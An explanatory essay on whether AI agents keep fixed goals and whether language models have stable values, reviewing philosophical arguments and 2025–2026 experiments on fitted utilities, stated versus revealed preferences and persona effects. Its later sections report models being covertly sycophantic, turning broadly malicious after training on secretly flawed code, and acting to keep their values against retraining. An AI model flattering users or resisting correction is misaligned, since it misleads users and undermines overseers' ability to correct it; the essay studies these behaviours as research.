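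The weak step in the argument is the move from knowing that a goal has no further justification to giving it up. Ben, the hockey fan, knows he can't justify wanting his team to win, but he still wants it. If Totschnig's machine gives up making paperclips because they serve no value it recognizes, then a concern for the values it does recognize was already guiding it, and a defender of fixed goals will say that this concern was its final goal. The defender would then have to show that the machine had this concern before it started to reflect.

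Louise Dennis, a computer scientist, replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She agrees that an AI may well change its utility function, but mainly because it won't be a perfect reasoner. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complicated as the world. A machine with an imperfect model might wrongly expect an action to leave its utility function unchanged. It might also settle for an action that is good enough, because looking for the best one would take too long, and so accept a change that a perfect maximiser would avoid.

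This is a good reason not to expect real machines to keep their goals forever, but it doesn't show that changing them is rational. A man who takes a job in finance to support his family, and comes to care about money for its own sake, has a new final goal that he never chose. Dennis also doubts that an agent needs to change its utility function to count as autonomous. Her example is a machine that makes paperclips only as part of serving humanity, and switches to another product when there are enough paperclips. Its highest goal is fixed, but most people watching it would probably say it was choosing its own aims.

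Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 to the idea that a superintelligent machine could have almost any goal. Writers who warn about such machines expect one that plays Go to realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing all humans would be bad, or that it ought to reflect on its goals. The line between the thoughts it is supposed to have and those it isn't seems arbitrary to them.

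Häggström answers that the machine could consider all these thoughts, but that being more intelligent doesn't mean accepting more of the claims it considers. It should reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad when it doesn't change the number of wins. If "bad" means "breaking the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad, but it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

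Häggström concedes that this answer fails if three disputed claims are all true: that there is an objectively correct morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and that discovering it would make the agent act on it. A machine might then give up paperclips because of what it had learned. Häggström doubts that all three claims are true, but he admits that his position is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked why a brilliant machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that switched for that reason had never had paperclips as its goal, and that its goal had been, in effect, "paperclips until I find something worthier". This reply assumes the point in dispute, that final goals can't change in this way.

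If intelligence puts no limits on goals, an agent could end up with almost any goal, but if the three claims about morality are true, it could end up with only one. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with this comparison, and adds that there might be a moderate number of goals at which reflection could stop, so that an agent's starting point would influence which one it reached but not completely determine it.

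### Minds without a fixed goal

All these arguments assume that an agent has a definite final goal. In the 2022 essay *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions this assumption. Many writers imagine an advanced AI as a set of abilities, such as planning and proving theorems, inside a "wrapper" that directs them all towards one permanent goal. People seem to have no wrapper, yet they became much more capable than other apes. The goal-preservation argument shows that an agent with a wrapper would protect it, but doesn't explain how the agent came to have one.

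A second essay, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), describes a child who loves spaceships at eight, studies spacecraft engineering at eighteen, and at thirty loves research on an abstract problem in physics. Each love grew out of the one before as the child learned more. A mind with a wrapper would learn just as much, but would have to use everything it learned to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. De Blanc's method would update what counts as a spaceship, but it wouldn't turn a love of spaceships into a love of physics. The physicist's final goals seem to have changed, and no fixed goal above them prevented the change.

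One reply to nostalgebraist compares a person with changing goals to a woman who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. The woman and the werewolf want such different things that each has a reason to restrain the other, or they could agree on a compromise and both stick to it. Either way, the shifting goals become fixed. This makes sense for a conflict that keeps recurring, but it is less convincing for the child, who isn't in conflict with the future physicist and might be delighted to hear about her.

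Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on the second essay, accepts that human values are not like a wrapper's goal. He thinks the real dispute is whether powerful agents without fixed goals would build agents that have them, because agents with fixed goals are better at getting things done. Another commenter, TurnTrout, thinks Nesov has given little evidence for this. Charlie Steiner argues that designers could program a goal to develop over time, and that the result would still be equivalent to some fixed goal. This is true of Dewey's drone, but if every way a child might grow up also counts as having a fixed goal, the word "fixed" means very little.

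Donald Hobson points out in the same discussion that losing the wrapper wouldn't make an agent reasonable. He imagines a machine that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and then makes staples. Its goal can change, but not in response to an argument. When people admire someone for reconsidering their goals, it is usually because the person does so for reasons they can explain, and few of the possible agents with changeable goals would do that.

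Biology gives some support to the view that minds can work without a single goal. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), living things use many separate mechanisms to judge what is good or bad for them, and these mechanisms evolved at different times and respond to different situations. The paper concludes that no single utility function could replace them, though one could still represent an animal's choices if those choices were consistent enough.

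Richard Ngo's work on value systematization suggests that an agent could start with many values and end up with few. Suppose an agent cares separately about telling the truth, keeping promises and repaying debts. It notices that all three preserve trust, and begins to treat them as cases of a single value, trustworthiness. At first it may act just as before, so it has only reinterpreted its values. But if it comes to care about honesty only as a means of preserving trust, honesty is no longer one of its final goals, and it has no objection to a lie that nobody will ever discover, which it would have objected to before.

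An agent that protected its original goals should resist this change as soon as it noticed the difference. But it might not notice, or its earlier values might never have been definite about secret lies, just as the goal of standing on the third square was never definite. Simplicity alone doesn't justify the change, because caring about nothing would be even simpler.

Online discussion in 2025 raised the possibility that an agent could also be wrong about its own top-level goal. The discussion concerned agents that use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Such an agent can state a goal and act on it, but its training also gives it tendencies that work like goals whether or not it states them. For example, it might say that its highest goal is to help people when its training has made it seek their approval. It could discover the mismatch by comparing its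 past decisions with its stated goal.

Suppose an agent says its goal is to help people, but notices that it flatters them to win approval. It could correct the description and say that it wants approval, which would change a belief about itself and not a goal. Or it could keep trying to help people and work against its habit of flattering them. That would change what it pursues if seeking approval had controlled its behavior until then. But if the stated goal had already guided some of its decisions, the agent may never have had a single top-level goal to be mistaken about. Someone could look for evidence by giving it a task where the helpful answer is sure to annoy the user, and comparing what it does before and after thinking about the mismatch.

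## Do AI language models have stable values beneath their answers?

A language model that claims to put helpfulness first but flatters its users is much like the man who praised his friend's bad novel, but researchers can test the model in ways that nobody could test him. A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can put the same question to it thousands of times, changing one word at a time, whereas the man could hear his friend's question for the first time only once. If the model's developer has published its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its answers, researchers can also look at what happens inside it as it answers. They can also train it further and see whether its values change.

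Language models also have a serious drawback as a test case, because a model could describe a set of values convincingly whether or not anything like them guided its choices. It first learns to predict the next word in human writing, which includes many descriptions of what people care about, and then its makers train it to behave as a helpful assistant.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

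The best-known evidence that models have values comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several sizes of Llama, to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500. The list included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers gave each pair to a model 20 times, ten times in each order, because models sometimes choose an option for its position.

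A model's answers to the same pair can vary, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. The range is a bell curve with an average, μ, and a variance, σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability, so a distance of 0 becomes 50% and a distance of 1 becomes 84%. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.2 and the kayak 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5:

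P(fall in poverty over kayak) = Φ((1.2 − 0.2) / √(0.5 + 0.5)) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84

The model should choose the fall in poverty about 17 times out of 20. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until predictions like this one match the model's answers as closely as possible. The researchers then test the predictions on pairs they had left out.

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the left-out choices correctly, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Predictions were generally more accurate for models that did better on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning (correlation 0.76). When asked questions that allowed freer answers, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60%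 of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Their results are good evidence that the choices follow a pattern rather than being random, but a system that had only learned how people usually rank events would also choose consistently. Almost everyone, for example, would rather see poverty fall than an asteroid hit the Earth. Such learning would also explain why larger models' rankings resembled one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. It explains less well the rankings that few people would endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied, for instance, that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

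### When a model is free not to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question's format had produced the unequal values placed on lives. They had GPT-4o compare people from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, it again put some nationalities above others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

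Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that such answers are largely products of the question, but that may be too quick. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny preferring any nationality if asked outright, so "no preference" could be a surface value its makers trained into it, and the forced choices could come from something else. Tie-breaking also doesn't easily explain a rate of ten to one, because someone who valued all lives equally and picked Japan only to break ties would still save ten Americans over one Japanese person. But Mazeika and colleagues derived the ten-to-one figure from curves fitted to many choices, so it is less direct evidence than it sounds.

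The format matters for other questions too. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or had the models reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

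Mazeika and colleagues had run similar checks on GPT-4o and its smaller version, changing the language, spelling, wording and labels, and found that the ranking of outcomes hardly changed. Both findings can be right, because a model's rankings may be steadier than its ratings, as the rankings of Ariely's students were steadier than their prices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found this pattern when twelve models chose between investments. The models ranked the investments with almost perfect consistency, and all twelve avoided risk to some degree. But moving an investment to a different place on the menu, or adding one that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

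A neutral option also affects whether a model's choices seem to match the values it states. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, two at a time. They then compared each model's stated ranking with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They used a rank correlation, which is about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The result depended on whether the models could answer "equal" or "depends":

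| Comparing values in the abstract | Choosing in dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | Had to choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Could stay neutral | Had to choose | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Could stay neutral | Could stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so each stated ranking in the middle row rests only on pairs where the model had a definite preference. Those preferences predicted its choices fairly well. In the bottom row, many models stayed neutral so often that there was little left to compare, so a low correlation there is not evidence that a model fails to act on its values. Someone who answers "it depends" when asked whether honesty outranks kindness can praise one bad novel and criticise another without contradiction.

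Mahajan and colleagues also tried reminding each model of its own stated ranking before it faced the dilemmas. The reminder seldom brought a model's choices closer to its ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further from theirs. If the rankings had described what guided the models' choices, a reminder should not have worsened the match, though a long list of values may have been distracting.

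### Having to do what one chooses

A model's choice in a dilemma has no consequences for the model, so these choices are a weak kind of revealed preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made each of 20 models carry out the tasks it chose. The models ranged in ability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. Neither this group nor the others tested any model released since August 2026.

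In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer, most of them from the website Quora. All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues measured this in Elo points, the scale on which chess players are rated, and the penalty for such a question was 310 points. The probability of choosing it over an otherwise similar question without that drawback is:

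1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14

Wang and colleagues call this avoidance of questions with unwelcome answers covert sycophancy. Avoiding a question isn't the same as lying, and the experiment doesn't show what a model would write if it had to answer. The measurement is also rough, because the models themselves judged which questions had unwelcome answers, and they often disagreed.

In another experiment, models could choose between a short and a long version of the same task. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues point out that companies often reward models for doing tedious work, so it is hard to see how that training could have produced the aversion. Models may instead have picked it up from human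 writing, which is full of complaints about boring jobs.

More capable models also had fewer cyclic preferences. This confirms the finding of Mazeika and colleagues in a setting where the models' choices had consequences, which makes it less likely that coherence appears only in answers to abstract questions.

### What a coherent ranking leaves open

When a model is about to write a word, it gives every possible next word a score, u, and turns the scores into probabilities. If "A" and "B" are the only possible replies, the odds are:

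P(A) / P(B) = e^((u(A) − u(B)) / τ)

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Apart from τ, this is the formula for noisily rational choice, and Buchanan and Foster show that it matches a standard model in economics. With an open language model, though, researchers can read the scores directly instead of inferring them from choices.

A high score does not mean that the model wants that answer. A model that completes the sentence "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a much higher score than "Lyon", but nobody would say that it wants the capital to be Paris. The formula fits any choice of words. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that whether the scores stay consistent from one question to the next has to be tested separately. Even consistent scores could come from either a steady preference or steady knowledge of what people prefer.

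A better test is whether a model's ranking affects anything besides its answers to questions about the ranking. A woman who cares more about the sick than about a new car would probably write a better speech to raise money for a hospital than to win the car. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this effect in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. Then they asked the model to enter a competition with an essay, a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If its work won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. In one version it came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third.

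Other language models judged the two pieces without knowing which outcome went with which. They preferred the piece written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, because when the researchers added a plea to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. Attaching a harmful cause to the prize made the work worse, and the judges preferred it to work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time.

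These results count against the idea that the fitted utilities work like human motives. But most of the outcomes were lives saved, differing only in the nationality, religion or species of those saved. A person who slightly prefers dogs to cats might work equally hard to save either. The drop in quality for harmful causes also shows that what a model writes can depend on what its work is for. Perhaps the models had a trained disposition to avoid helping with harm, but none to work harder for one good cause than for another.

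A coherent pattern of choices shows that a model has a lasting tendency to choose one way rather than another, which lets an observer predict similar choices. It doesn't show that the model wants the outcome for its own sake, or that the same ranking will guide its choices in a different kind of task.

### The reasons models give

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' choices with the reasons they gave, much as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how reliably patients take the drug), and then named the attribute that had mattered most.

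From 400 such problems, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety, 0.5 for adherence and 0.3 for durability. Drug A is two levels better than drug B on efficacy, one level worse on safety, equal on adherence and one level better on durability:

Score for A over B = 1 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5

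P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

Efficacy is the strongest factor in favour of A, so if the model chooses A and gives durability as its reason, that reason doesn't match the one inferred from its choices.

Across drugs, public policies and software, the estimated weights predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute the model named as its reason matched the inferred one 61.0% of the time. Many mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed about equally. The named and inferred reasons differed in 42% of these near ties, but in only 11% of cases where one attribute was clearly ahead.

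The inferred reason is an estimate, so it could be the wrong one. To check, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two reasons differed and gave the model the same problem again with one attribute removed. This would be almost impossible with a person, who would remember the first attempt. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the reason the model had named. The model's choices were therefore better evidence of its reasons than its explanations were, though the explanations were still informative.

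Freedman and Toni say the models have "superficial beliefs", meaning stable patterns in what they do, and make no claim about what produces those patterns. An interpretationist would be content with that, but someone who thinks deep values are hidden causes will want to look inside the model.

### One model, many characters

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied the internal activity of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose which of two tasks to do, drawing from a pool of 6,000, and used its choices to fit a utility to each task. They then searched for a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, measured after it had read a task, that would predict the task's utility.

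On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Activity could correlate with choices without affecting them, so the researchers also changed the activity, pushing it toward higher predicted utility for one task and lower for the other. Gemma chose a task about 99% of the time when they pushed its activity for that task toward higher utility, and about 1% when they pushed it toward lower utility. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. This is much stronger evidence of an inner cause than a questionnaire could provide.

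But the model's preferences depended on the character it was playing. Companies train models to answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make them answer as someone else. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, its ranking of tasks had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's ranking. The weights they had found for the assistant still weakly predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. If the weights had tracked only the assistant's preferences, that correlation should have been about −0.15. Pushing the model's activity in the same direction also changed the choices of every character they tried.

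The model therefore seems to reuse some of the same machinery to mark an option as attractive, whichever character it is playing. An actor does something similar when she works out what Lady Macbeth would want, but she also has wants of her own that persist after the performance. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stayed the same across the model's characters and found no clear sign of any, though they tested only a few characters, and a more complicated method might find some. On present evidence, the best candidates for these models' deep values are the assistant's values, which last only while the model is playing the assistant.

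### Drift, retraining and resistance

Further training can change a model's preferences quite easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to answer as a citizens' assembly would, using another language model to simulate the citizens. The model's agreement with the simulated assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to accept a chosen amount of risk, and the risk in its investments then closely matched that amount.

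In these cases the researchers changed the preferences they meant to change. Narrow training can also have much broader effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice, or wrote that AI should enslave humans, in reply to questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally bad in both sets, so the model must have learned something about the motive for writing it. One explanation, which fits the results of Gilg and colleagues, is that the training changed the character the model plays by default, since someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways.

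Models can also drift from a goal without further training. Rauno Arike and colleagues reported in 2025 on an experiment in which they gave models a goal, then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals during a long task. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words and parts of words).

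Mazeika and colleagues found that models' answers hardly drifted when questions about outcomes were placed in the middle of long software records. But those records were unrelated to the outcomes and gave the models no reason to change their answers. An assigned goal is also more like an instruction than a deep value. A model could drift from one without any change in its deep values, just as a salesman can forget this month's target during a busy week and still care about the same things.

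If the goal-preservation argument is right, a capable enough model would object to having its values changed. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed, though the researchers caution that this doesn't show models actively resisting change. In other experiments, some models have acted to keep their present values when they had reason to expect that training would change them. This fits the argument, but a model that had learned from stories about machines defying their makers might do the same without reasoning about its goals.
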